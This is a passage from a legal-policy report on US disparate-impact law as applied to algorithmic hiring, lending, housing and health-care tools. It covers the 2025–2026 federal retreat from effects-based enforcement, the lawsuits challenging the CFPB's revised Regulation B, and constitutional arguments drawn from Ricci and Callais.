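HUD (2024) accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in choosing tenants who will pay the rent. It advised landlords and tenant-screening companies to use criteria relevant to that interest, tell applicants the criteria, and let them correct errors. NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies* called the guidance "strong and comprehensive" and reported that it covered credit scores, criminal records, eviction filings and machine learning. The National Apartment Association, which represents landlords, told its members that the guidance did not change the Fair Housing Act, but warned them that HUD considered landlords responsible for their decisions even if another company did the screening.

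A second document, described in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024), addressed advertisers and online platforms. HUD advised platforms to handle housing ads separately, test who receives them, and look for less discriminatory delivery models. Meta had already accepted similar duties in its settlement with the Justice Department, but its competitors had not. The guidance set out what the government expected of those competitors but created no new means of enforcement.

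### How a cost prediction hid sicker patients

The best-known evidence of algorithmic discrimination in health care is a study that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. A large hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program that offered extra nursing and easier access to appointments. It automatically identified patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%.

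The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

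The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were. As with the supervisors' rankings in *Albemarle*, the problem was the outcome the developer chose to predict.

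A less discriminatory alternative was available. Training models on the same data to predict chronic illness instead of total cost raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### The Section 1557 rule on patient-care tools

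HHS issued a broad regulation under Section 1557 in May 2024. It requires human review of some machine translations and covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a covered provider or insurer uses to support clinical decisions. The definition in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) includes "automated or non-automated" tools, so it covers a formula on a printed card as well as an AI model. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition excludes software for scheduling, billing codes or staffing, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to such software.

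The rule has three parts:

1. A provider must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those traits.
3. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The first part states the general duty in a clinical setting, and the other two tell the provider how to look for a violation. If a hospital never checked which of its tools use race, an investigator could find that it had violated the second part without proving that any patient received worse care. A hospital that made reasonable efforts could still violate the first part.

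The search works best for tools that openly use a protected trait. For years, a common formula for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient with an initial estimate of 18 would get 20.9, above the limit of 20 for starting to earn waiting time for a transplant. Under the rule, a hospital using that formula would have to identify it and deal with the risk.

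It works less well for the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied. That algorithm excluded race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. The third part then refers to the risk of discrimination in general, which should include race, but a hospital that checked only for unequal results by age and sex would have missed the problem. If the developer had also removed age and sex, the algorithm could have harmed Black patients just as much, but the hospital would have been subject only to the general ban, with no specific duty to examine the algorithm.

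The rule does not define "reasonable efforts" or require any particular test. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider factors including a provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools. This flexibility makes the duty manageable for a small clinic but hard to enforce against one that makes only a modest effort.

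The rule remains in force. Providers had to comply with the second and third parts from May 1, 2025, more than three months after the administration that wrote them left office. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that the others still applied.

In July 2026, however, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, reports that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. HHS will now treat racial disparities only as possible evidence of intent. Its announcement did not mention Section 1557, but that law borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. HHS could therefore decide that an algorithm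 like the one in the 2019 study violates the first part of the rule only if the provider intended to discriminate. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk would remain, but their effect depends on whether HHS chooses to investigate, because patients probably cannot sue over them, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Sandoval*.

### EEOC v. iTutorGroup

The EEOC's best-known case about hiring software involved no statistics. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's 2022 complaint, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In 2020 it rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. One of them, Wendy Pincus, applied with her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. She then submitted an otherwise identical application with a more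 recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

The company denied wrongdoing and agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 for each rejected applicant. News reports called it the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. But according to the EEOC's description, the software only compared an applicant's age with a fixed limit, which a clerk could have done by hand.

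It was also a disparate treatment case because the company had set the age limits itself, so the EEOC did not need to measure selection rates, and the company could not defend the limits by showing that they predicted good teaching. A model that inferred age from graduation years and unintentionally rejected older applicants would have been much harder to challenge, because the EEOC would have had to prove an unequal effect and persuade the court that the ADEA allows applicants to bring effects claims.

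### How few cases tested an AI system's effects

Before January 2025, no federal agency won a court ruling that an AI system was unlawful because of its unequal effects. The Justice Department made that claim in *United States v. Meta*, but filed the settlement along with the complaint. Otherwise, the agencies mostly supported private plaintiffs. The Justice Department filed a statement in *Louis v. SafeRent* arguing that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening algorithms, and the EEOC supported the plaintiff's argument in *Mobley v. Workday* that a software vendor can be an employer's agent.

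The EEOC was still willing to bring disparate-impact cases. In April 2024 it sued the convenience store chain Sheetz over criminal record checks that rejected about 14.5% of Black applicants and less than 8% of white applicants. The case concerned a conventional screening policy, not an AI model.

The FTC used consumer protection law to act against unequal effects. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security purposes for five years. The case addressed a harm that civil rights law might not have reached, but it did not settle what disparate impact requires of an AI system.

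Part of the explanation is that cases can take years. Pincus applied in March 2020, and her case took more than three years to settle even though she had clear evidence. The EEOC also receives far more complaints than it can take to court. In the 2023 fiscal year it received about 81,000 charges and filed 143 lawsuits. Rejected applicants rarely know that a model assessed them, so few of those charges probably mentioned one.

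### Did the guidance change what firms did?

Supporters of guidance can argue that firms act on it before anyone sues, because their lawyers read what the agencies publish and advice to question vendors is easy to follow. Guidance can also influence courts. The EEOC wrote in 2022 that a software vendor could be an employer's agent, and Judge Lin accepted that theory in *Mobley* two years later. But she relied on the statutes and earlier decisions, so she might well have reached the same result without the EEOC's guidance.

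Evidence from lending suggests that inspections mattered more than published guidance. CFPB examiners can demand a lender's models without suing. In January 2025 the agency reported that its examiners had tested credit card lenders' scoring models, found racial disparities, and used openly available software to build alternatives that appeared to predict about as well with smaller disparities. It told the lenders to improve their own searches for such alternatives. It also told them to test how they chose the reasons they gave for denials, a subject on which it had issued its first circular more than two years earlier. Guidance alone had not led these lenders to do enough, but they may not be typical, because examiners' reports describe the firms that fell short.

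In health care, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 on a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. These figures predate the Section 1557 rule, so they show how much hospital practice had to change under it. Firms and professions can also act without a federal rule. In 2021, two professional societies recommended dropping the race adjustment from the kidney formula, three years before HHS required providers to look for such tools.

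A related rule from 2023 required vendors of certified health record software to disclose how they trained and tested their AI tools, which would help hospitals identify tools that use race. HHS's health technology office has since proposed removing the requirement because there is "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures improved patient care, according to Healthcare Dive. The requirement had taken effect only at the beginning of 2025, so there had been little time for such evidence to appear.

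Nobody appears to have compared firms' practices before and after any of this guidance, so its effect is uncertain. It probably had the most effect in banking, where examiners already had access to the models and lenders expected further examinations. An employer that ignored the EEOC's advice faced no routine inspection and only a small chance of a federal lawsuit.

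## What changed when federal agencies stopped enforcing against discriminatory effects?

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to consider amending or repealing the regulations that impose such liability. Its stated policy was to eliminate the liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that disparate-impact law presumes discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, and that defendants can hardly ever rebut the presumption. This exaggerates, since an employer can defend any practice it shows is job-related. But the argument has some force for AI models, because an employer that has never checked whether its model predicts job performance will probably lose once a plaintiff proves that outcomes differ between groups.

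An executive order cannot amend a statute or bind judges or private plaintiffs. The agencies could change only their own cases, inspections, regulations, guidance and data collection.

| Date | Who | Step | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14281 | In force |
| July 2025 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks | Removed effects analysis from fair lending examinations | In force |
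| September 2025 | EEOC | Closed pending charges that relied on effects | Complete |
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Repealed its Title VI rules on effects | In force |
| January 2026 | HUD | Proposed to repeal its Fair Housing Act rule on effects | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| April 2026 | CFPB | Removed the effects test from its credit rules | In force since July 21; two lawsuits pending |
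| May to July 2026 | Interior, Transportation, Agriculture, Labor, HHS | Repealed their own Title VI rules on effects | In force |
| June 2026 | EEOC | Adopted an enforcement plan that favors cases over intent | In force |
| October 2026 | EEOC | Sent its plan to withdraw the 1978 selection guidelines to the White House | Final rule projected to take effect in January 2027 |
| December 2026 | EEOC | Voted to end annual reports on companies' workforces by race and sex | Approved 2–1 on December 8 |

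### Closed cases and repealed rules

In June 2025 the EEOC asked a court to let it drop its suit against Sheetz over criminal record checks. In September it announced that it would close all pending charges based on discriminatory effects, and it did so within the month, de Kervor and Levine report. A worker whose charge is closed can still sue within 90 days of receiving a notice from the agency. But filing a charge is free, and EEOC investigators can demand an employer's applicant records before anyone goes to court. Workers who sue on their own usually need a lawyer, and they have to persuade a judge that their claim is plausible before they see any records, as Mary Louis and Derek Mobley did.

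The EEOC's formal policies took longer to change. For much of 2025, the agency had too few members to vote because Trump had removed two Democratic commissioners, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, could remove the 2023 guidance on AI and selection rates from the website without a vote, because an earlier chair had issued it without one. After a second Republican commissioner joined, the new majority adopted an enforcement plan on June 4, 2026, promising to "minimize reliance" on discriminatory effects. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

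In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule ending its ban on funding recipients' use of "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. As Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, the department skipped public comment by invoking an exception for rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The department coordinates Title VI enforcement across the government, and other agencies soon copied its rule. The National Law Review found that the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments gave the same reasons for their repeals, including the *Sandoval* decision and the executive order.

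HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its rule on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts. It gave the public 30 days to comment instead of its usual 60 because, it said, the repeal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. HUD also pointed out that since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so its rule carried little weight in court. The basic right to sue largely doesn't depend on the rule, because it comes from *Inclusive Communities*. But the rule also settled practical questions, such as who must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Without it, courts in different parts of the country could answer those questions differently for the same screening company.

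The CFPB made the largest change for private companies. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to credit. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide for lenders by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the regulation now states that the effects test does not apply. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait.

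Suppose a lender's model charges more to people who shop at certain discount stores, and those shoppers are disproportionately Black. Under the old regulation, the lender had to show that using this shopping data met a legitimate business need. Under the new one, a regulator has to show that the lender used the data in order to charge Black borrowers more. If software chose that data from thousands of candidate inputs because it improved the predictions, the lender may have had no such intention.

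The CFPB also narrowed its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and the CFPB says it does not cover decisions about where to advertise. If an algorithm shows a credit card ad almost entirely to white users, the delivery pattern falls outside the ban because it is not a statement. The CFPB added that an encouraging message aimed at one group cannot discourage people who were not meant to receive it.

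### The lawsuits against the credit rule

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking federal courts to strike down the new Regulation B. The nonprofits National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy filed the first suit in Washington on May 27, 2026, with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for bias. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

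Both sides in the first suit rely on the wording of the ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB sees no reference to effects in that phrase. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs respond that the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs* to describe barriers that Title VII forbids. But the comparison is weakened because Title VII itself says "because of", and the phrase in *Griggs* is the Court's own.

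The history of the credit statute gives them better arguments. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*. In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered bills that would have limited the ECOA to intentional discrimination and passed neither. Courts are often wary of reading much into failed bills, but these at least show that some members of Congress thought the existing law covered effects.

The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. The agency allowed 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving, and received more than 64,000. According to the complaint, the agency acknowledged that the changes were likely to increase credit discrimination. The Senate has never confirmed Russell Vought, who signed the rule as acting director, for the post, and the plaintiffs argue that he had no authority to issue it. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised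 ECOA rule* (2026), an article on the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, predicts that judges will be skeptical of this argument.

The rule took effect on July 21 because the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend it during the case. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the court had not scheduled a hearing.

A ruling that the CFPB followed a faulty process would send the rule back to the agency without deciding what the ECOA means. A ruling on what the ECOA means would probably reach the Supreme Court. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the lower courts in Washington would accept claims based on discriminatory effects and that the Supreme Court might well reject them. It suspects that the administration wanted a test case for this reason. The Massachusetts suit makes Supreme Court review more likely, since a second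 appeals court could disagree with the first.

Even a complete victory would not force the CFPB to bring discriminatory-effects cases, but it would restore the old text, which would help private borrowers who sue and make lenders' lawyers more cautious.

### What each statute still provides

**Title VII** has lost the least legal force. The statute itself bans unjustified discriminatory effects, and workers can sue to enforce that ban. They must still file a charge with the EEOC first, even though the agency is unlikely to pursue an effects theory. The three-step test from 1991 still applies to an applicant rejected by a résumé model. The ADEA's text and private right to sue are also unchanged, and the dispute over applicants continues.

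**Title VI** has lost the most force, because its ban on discriminatory effects existed only in regulations that agencies have been repealing. Suppose a federally funded state program uses an AI model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and the model flags Black claimants twice as often as white claimants with similar records. In 2024, the federal department funding the program could have opened a case based on that disparity and threatened to cut off the money. If it has since repealed its rule, it now needs evidence that the state intended to discriminate.

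Private plaintiffs already needed evidence of intent. They can still rely on *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed judges to infer intent from circumstances. A judge considers how unequal the effect is, the history of the decision, and whether officials departed from their normal procedures. This framework suits a zoning vote better than a model, because a state that bought the fraud software through ordinary procurement may have no suspicious history or departure to find. But if officials learned of the gap and kept using the model, their emails could help show intent.

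The *Arlington Heights* approach also gives federal agencies a reason to keep asking for statistics. The Labor Department kept its requirement that recipients have racial data available, and said the repeal does not stop anyone from using unequal outcomes as evidence of intent. Attorney General Pam Bondi went further in July 2025 guidance, warning recipients of federal money that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies if they "correlate with" protected characteristics. De Kervor and Levine see a contradiction, because correlation is evidence of an effect and the Justice Department has rejected effects as a basis for liability.

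The ECOA's text and private right of action are unchanged, but the regulation that used to support effects claims now contradicts them. A borrower who sues over a credit model can argue that judges owe the CFPB's interpretation no deference and must read the statute for themselves. The lender can make the same argument against the 50 years of earlier interpretation.

Effects claims under the Fair Housing Act rest on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which no agency can overturn. Mortgage lenders therefore remain exposed to these claims even if the new reading of the ECOA prevails. A bank that builds its mortgage and credit card models in the same way could then face effects claims over the mortgage model but perhaps not over the credit card model.

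**Disability law** has changed much less. A deaf applicant such as D.K. can bring the same claim today as in 2024. The main federal retreat has been to delay the web accessibility standards.

### What went with the enforcers

The statutes survive, but most private cases against secret models have depended on help that the agencies used to give.

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its attorneys to reassignments and resignations, according to de Kervor and Levine, and its leaders redirected the remaining staff to the president's priorities. The administration also tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's employees. A federal appeals court blocked the plan in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*), but the agency can keep its examiners without having them test lenders' models for racial gaps.

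Littler (2026) preliminarily counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits over substantive claims in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly a third fewer than the 143 filed in 2023. Few of the earlier suits concerned disparate impact, so the drop is a poor measure of what plaintiffs with disparate-impact claims lost.

Routine inspections of banks probably mattered more, because they did not require a complaint. The OCC no longer has its examiners analyze effects, and the CFPB has disclaimed the legal theory behind its examiners' work. The Labor Department used to do similar reviews of large federal contractors' hiring figures under a 1965 executive order on affirmative action, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

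Since 1966, companies with 100 or more employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers in each job category to the EEOC every year. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports, arguing that they may encourage employers to favor minorities and women, and that requiring every large employer to classify its workers by race, without any allegation against it, may be unconstitutional. The commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to end the company reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

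Lucas told NPR that the agency can still subpoena the figures during an investigation. That helps only after an investigation has begun. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, said the reports let investigators quickly see which employers deserved attention. Losing the reports matters more when software rejects applicants, because few of them know to file a charge.

In 2025 the CFPB also postponed a rule requiring lenders to report data on small-business loan applications, including those from women and minority owners, and then proposed to rewrite it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rise Economy v. Vought* describes a lawsuit over the delay.

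The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, set out the records employers should keep on how each selection procedure affects each group, and explain how to show that a test with unequal results is still job-related. Without them, plaintiffs would lose a benchmark that judges know, and employers would lose a recognized way to defend a hiring model.

The National Law Review notes that the EEOC's action would leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. But OPM, the agency that manages the federal civil service, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Judges may still refer to the guidelines, as they do to other withdrawn documents, and they must still follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Albemarle*.

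Government settlements have proved less durable than court judgments. The Justice Department ended its first civil rights settlement over environmental conditions on its own authority. But when the CFPB and the mortgage company Townstone jointly asked a Chicago judge to undo a $105,000 judgment over discouraging Black applicants, the judge refused. The agency claimed it had originally sued because it disliked the company's speech, a claim the judge called "breathtaking" and "unpersuasive", according to National Mortgage News' *Judge rejects CFPB motion to undo redlining settlement*. Meta's agreement on housing ads expired in June 2026, and the Justice Department has little reason to seek another because it rejects effects liability. Private tenants made the SafeRent settlement, so a change of administration doesn't threaten it.

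Briefs like those supporting the plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent* and *Mobley v. Workday* required few agency resources, and they showed judges that the government accepted a new application of an old statute. Federal lawyers can now cite official opinions in support of defendants.

In May 2026 the White House budget office also proposed to bar grant recipients from using federal money to promote or support theories of disparate-impact liability unless a law expressly requires it. Local fair housing groups, which investigate landlords and bring many private cases, often rely on federal grants.

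### How long the risk lasts

The legal risk for a company that stops worrying about discriminatory effects depends on more than the current administration. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, and the time limits for suing differ widely by statute. The table applies these limits to a decision that a model made on September 1, 2026.

| Statute | Time limit | Last day for the person affected |
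|---|---|---|
| Title VII | File an EEOC charge within 300 days in most states, 180 in others | June 28, 2027, or February 28, 2027 |
| Fair Housing Act | Sue within two years | September 1, 2028 |
| ECOA | Sue within five years | September 1, 2031 |

The ECOA's time limit applies to the government as well. On its first day in office, a new administration could sue over any loan decision made since January 2024, including every one made under this administration. However, the ECOA also protects a lender from liability for anything it did in good faith "in conformity with" an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could argue that it relied on the 2026 text. A plaintiff could respond that the CFPB told lenders how it reads the law but did not approve any particular model, so a lender that used a discriminatory model was not acting in conformity with the rule.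 Billions of dollars in potential claims could depend on which argument is right, but no court appears to have considered the question for the new rule.

Title VII has a much shorter filing deadline, but an employer's continued use of a model can start a new filing period. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), Chicago had set a cutoff score for a firefighters' exam and then hired from the top scorers in several rounds over the following years. The Supreme Court unanimously held that applicants could challenge a later round even if they had missed the deadline for challenging the cutoff. An employer that adopted a résumé model in 2025 and still uses it in 2029 could therefore face charges over the 2029 rejections, although most people rejected earlier would have missed the deadline.

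For Title VI, waiting probably removes the risk. A later administration could restore the rules on effects, but it could hardly punish a state for conduct that no rule prohibited at the time. Restoring them might also be slow. President Biden told HUD in January 2021 to reconsider the previous administration's rule on discriminatory effects in housing, but HUD did not publish the replacement until March 2023.

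### Are firms still testing their models?

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from companies that sell tests for discriminatory effects. In the complaint against the CFPB, BLDS alleges that clients have already cut spending on its services and that others likely will. The National Fair Housing Alliance alleges that lenders have less reason to use the Alliance's FairLens platform to check a model's effects and try fairer versions. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reported that BLDS and SolasAI expected demand to fall.

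These plaintiffs must show that the rule harmed them in order to sue, so they have a reason to emphasize lost business, and none of their allegations has gone through a trial. A lender could also spend less on consultants because it has moved the testing in-house. Still, one would expect demand to fall, because many lenders did only limited searches for fairer models even when examiners were checking them.

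A lender now has less reason to look for a gap between groups and some reason to avoid correcting one. The National Fair Housing Alliance complains that the CFPB treats work to reduce disparities as encouraging intentional discrimination. Under the new text of Regulation B, a neutral criterion can be unlawful if a lender uses it as a proxy to *advantage* a group. If a lender replaces a model because another approves more Black applicants, a hostile regulator might call the new model's inputs intentional proxies. The lender has a good defense, since it compared only group totals, but making it may cost money.

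Employers have a similar worry. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Two months earlier, IBM agreed to pay $17.1 million to settle Justice Department allegations about demographic hiring goals and benefits based on race and sex. Choosing a fairer model is legally different from setting hiring goals, but a cautious manager may avoid both.

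Law firms mostly advise clients to keep testing for discriminatory effects. Greenberg Traurig warns lenders not to treat the new credit rule as permission to stop, since private borrowers and some states can still bring claims over such effects. De Kervor and Levine give employers the same advice about AI hiring tools.

Companies that follow the usual advice to test under attorney-client privilege may keep testing without outsiders knowing. Mortgage lenders have the strongest reason to continue, because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. A decline in testing should therefore appear first in credit cards, car loans and small-business lending, where the ECOA is usually the only federal discrimination statute a borrower can use.

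## Is it constitutional to impose liability for effects without intent?

The agencies that withdrew from disparate-impact enforcement justified the change partly by arguing that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. A later administration could resume enforcement, but if the Supreme Court accepted this argument, Congress could not restore the liability by passing another statute.

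The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same rule. The rule does not bind private employers, so the constitutional argument against disparate-impact law concerns what the government makes them do. Its supporters believe the law pushes employers into racial discrimination that the government itself could not commit.

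### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city had 15 vacancies, and its rules let it consider only the 19 top scorers, of whom 17 were white, two were Hispanic and none were Black. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city threw the results out, and 18 firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued for intentional discrimination.

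In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of promotion exams. The city had discarded the results because of race, which Title VII allowed only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. The Court found no such basis, because the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that the city refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court interpreted only Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

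Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the harder question. In his view, disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require others to do so. New Haven's later experience gives this some support. A few months after the ruling, a Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, sued over the exams' unequal effect. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2011.

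Scalia also suggested that courts might uphold the law by treating unequal effects as an "evidentiary tool" for finding hidden intentional discrimination. But he doubted that Title VII fits this description, because it gives no defense to an employer that acted in good faith.

### The argument at full strength

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel adopted the defense that Scalia had doubted. Its opinion answered a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The argument has four steps:

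1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another.
2. Almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so a ban on unequal effects exposes almost every employer.
3. An employer's surest protection is to even out its numbers, which means making decisions by race.
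4. The government may not pressure private employers into racial discrimination, just as it may not discriminate itself.

The Office's definition of racial discrimination makes the argument much broader. In its view, changing a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination, because the change disadvantages the group that ends up with fewer places. For this it cited a nonbinding dissent by Justice Samuel Alito from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

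The Office did not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provision is void. When one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, lawyers look for another that the text can reasonably bear. The Office read the provision as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and set three limits that it considered essential:

- **Business purpose.** An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid purpose. Courts should presume that common requirements, including aptitude tests and high school diplomas, are job-related.
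- **Causation.** The plaintiff must identify the practice and plausibly allege in the complaint that the practice itself, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. The plaintiff must later prove this.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would have a smaller unequal effect and serve the employer equally well, including in cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

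The presumption about diplomas and aptitude tests is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down those requirements. The Office argued that the facts of *Griggs* suggested intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and then introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court ruled against the company without finding a discriminatory purpose.

### What the Office took from *Callais*

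The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. The case involved Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting practices that result in a racial group having less opportunity than other voters to elect its preferred candidates. In 2022 a federal judge held that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second majority-Black district. The state drew one, and opponents sued, arguing that the new map sorted voters by race.

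The Supreme Court agreed with the opponents, six to three, holding that Section 2 imposes liability only when circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Section 2 therefore had not required Louisiana to draw the second district, so the state could not justify using race to draw it.

The Office reasoned that if Section 2's language about results requires evidence of likely intent, Title VII's language can too, and that the Court should "update" *Griggs* as it had updated its voting cases. It also borrowed the requirement that an alternative serve the defendant's goals "just as well". Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that *Callais* reduced a results test to a restatement of the Constitution's ban on purposeful discrimination. If that is right, applying the same method to Title VII would reduce its test in the same way.

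Part of *Callais* does not apply easily to private employers. The Court reasoned that Congress may enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only purposeful racial discrimination in voting, but may not enlarge it. Congress regulates private employers under its power over interstate commerce, which is not limited to purposeful discrimination. The reasoning could matter more when the employer is a state government, because Congress relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to let state workers sue for damages. For private companies, the Office's argument depends mainly on the claim that disparate-impact law compels race-based decisions.

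### A model slightly better than chance

Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply for 200 jobs, and half of each group would do the job well. Random hiring would produce about 100 good workers. The employer instead uses Model A and hires 104. The model's vendor tested it on past workers. Of the 10,000 it rated highly, 5,200 did well, against 5,000 expected by chance. The difference is about four standard errors, so the advantage is real but tiny. Across the 1,000 applicants, the correlation between being chosen by the model and performing well is about 0.02, where 1 would be perfect.

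| | Random hiring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants hired | 120 of 600 (20%) | 144 of 600 (24%) | 126 of 600 (21%) |
| Black applicants hired | 80 of 400 (20%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | 74 of 400 (18.5%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Hires who do the job well | 100 | 104 | 103 |

Model A gives the employer four more good workers and 24 fewer Black workers than random hiring would. Under the usual approach, a rejected Black applicant could easily prove the disparity, since a 10-point gap is about 3.9 standard errors. The employer would then have to prove business necessity. Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure is subject to close review when a large study finds a weak correlation and the procedure has a large unequal effect. Model A meets both conditions. Courts have never fixed a minimum correlation, so the employer could still win, but its case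 would be poor.

Under the Office's reading, the employer would almost certainly win. Model A does slightly better than chance, so using it is rational. The employer might even win without the vendor's study, because matching a résumé to a job description has a plausible connection to the job. A plaintiff would have a better chance against a model that rewarded something with no such connection, like having played lacrosse at school.

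Model B would not win the case for the plaintiff. It hires 18 more Black applicants but one fewer good worker, so it is not equally effective. Even if both models hired 104 good workers, the plaintiff would still have to prove that they perform equally well. Among 200 hires, the number of good workers typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so the employer could dispute almost any comparison.

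Some employers could still be liable under the requirement, since computers make alternatives easier to find. In *Callais* the Court observed that a plaintiff with mapping software can readily produce a map that meets all the state's goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. Software can often do the same for hiring models, but rejected applicants, unlike voters, who can get census data, usually cannot get the data they would need to train an alternative.

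### The credit opinion

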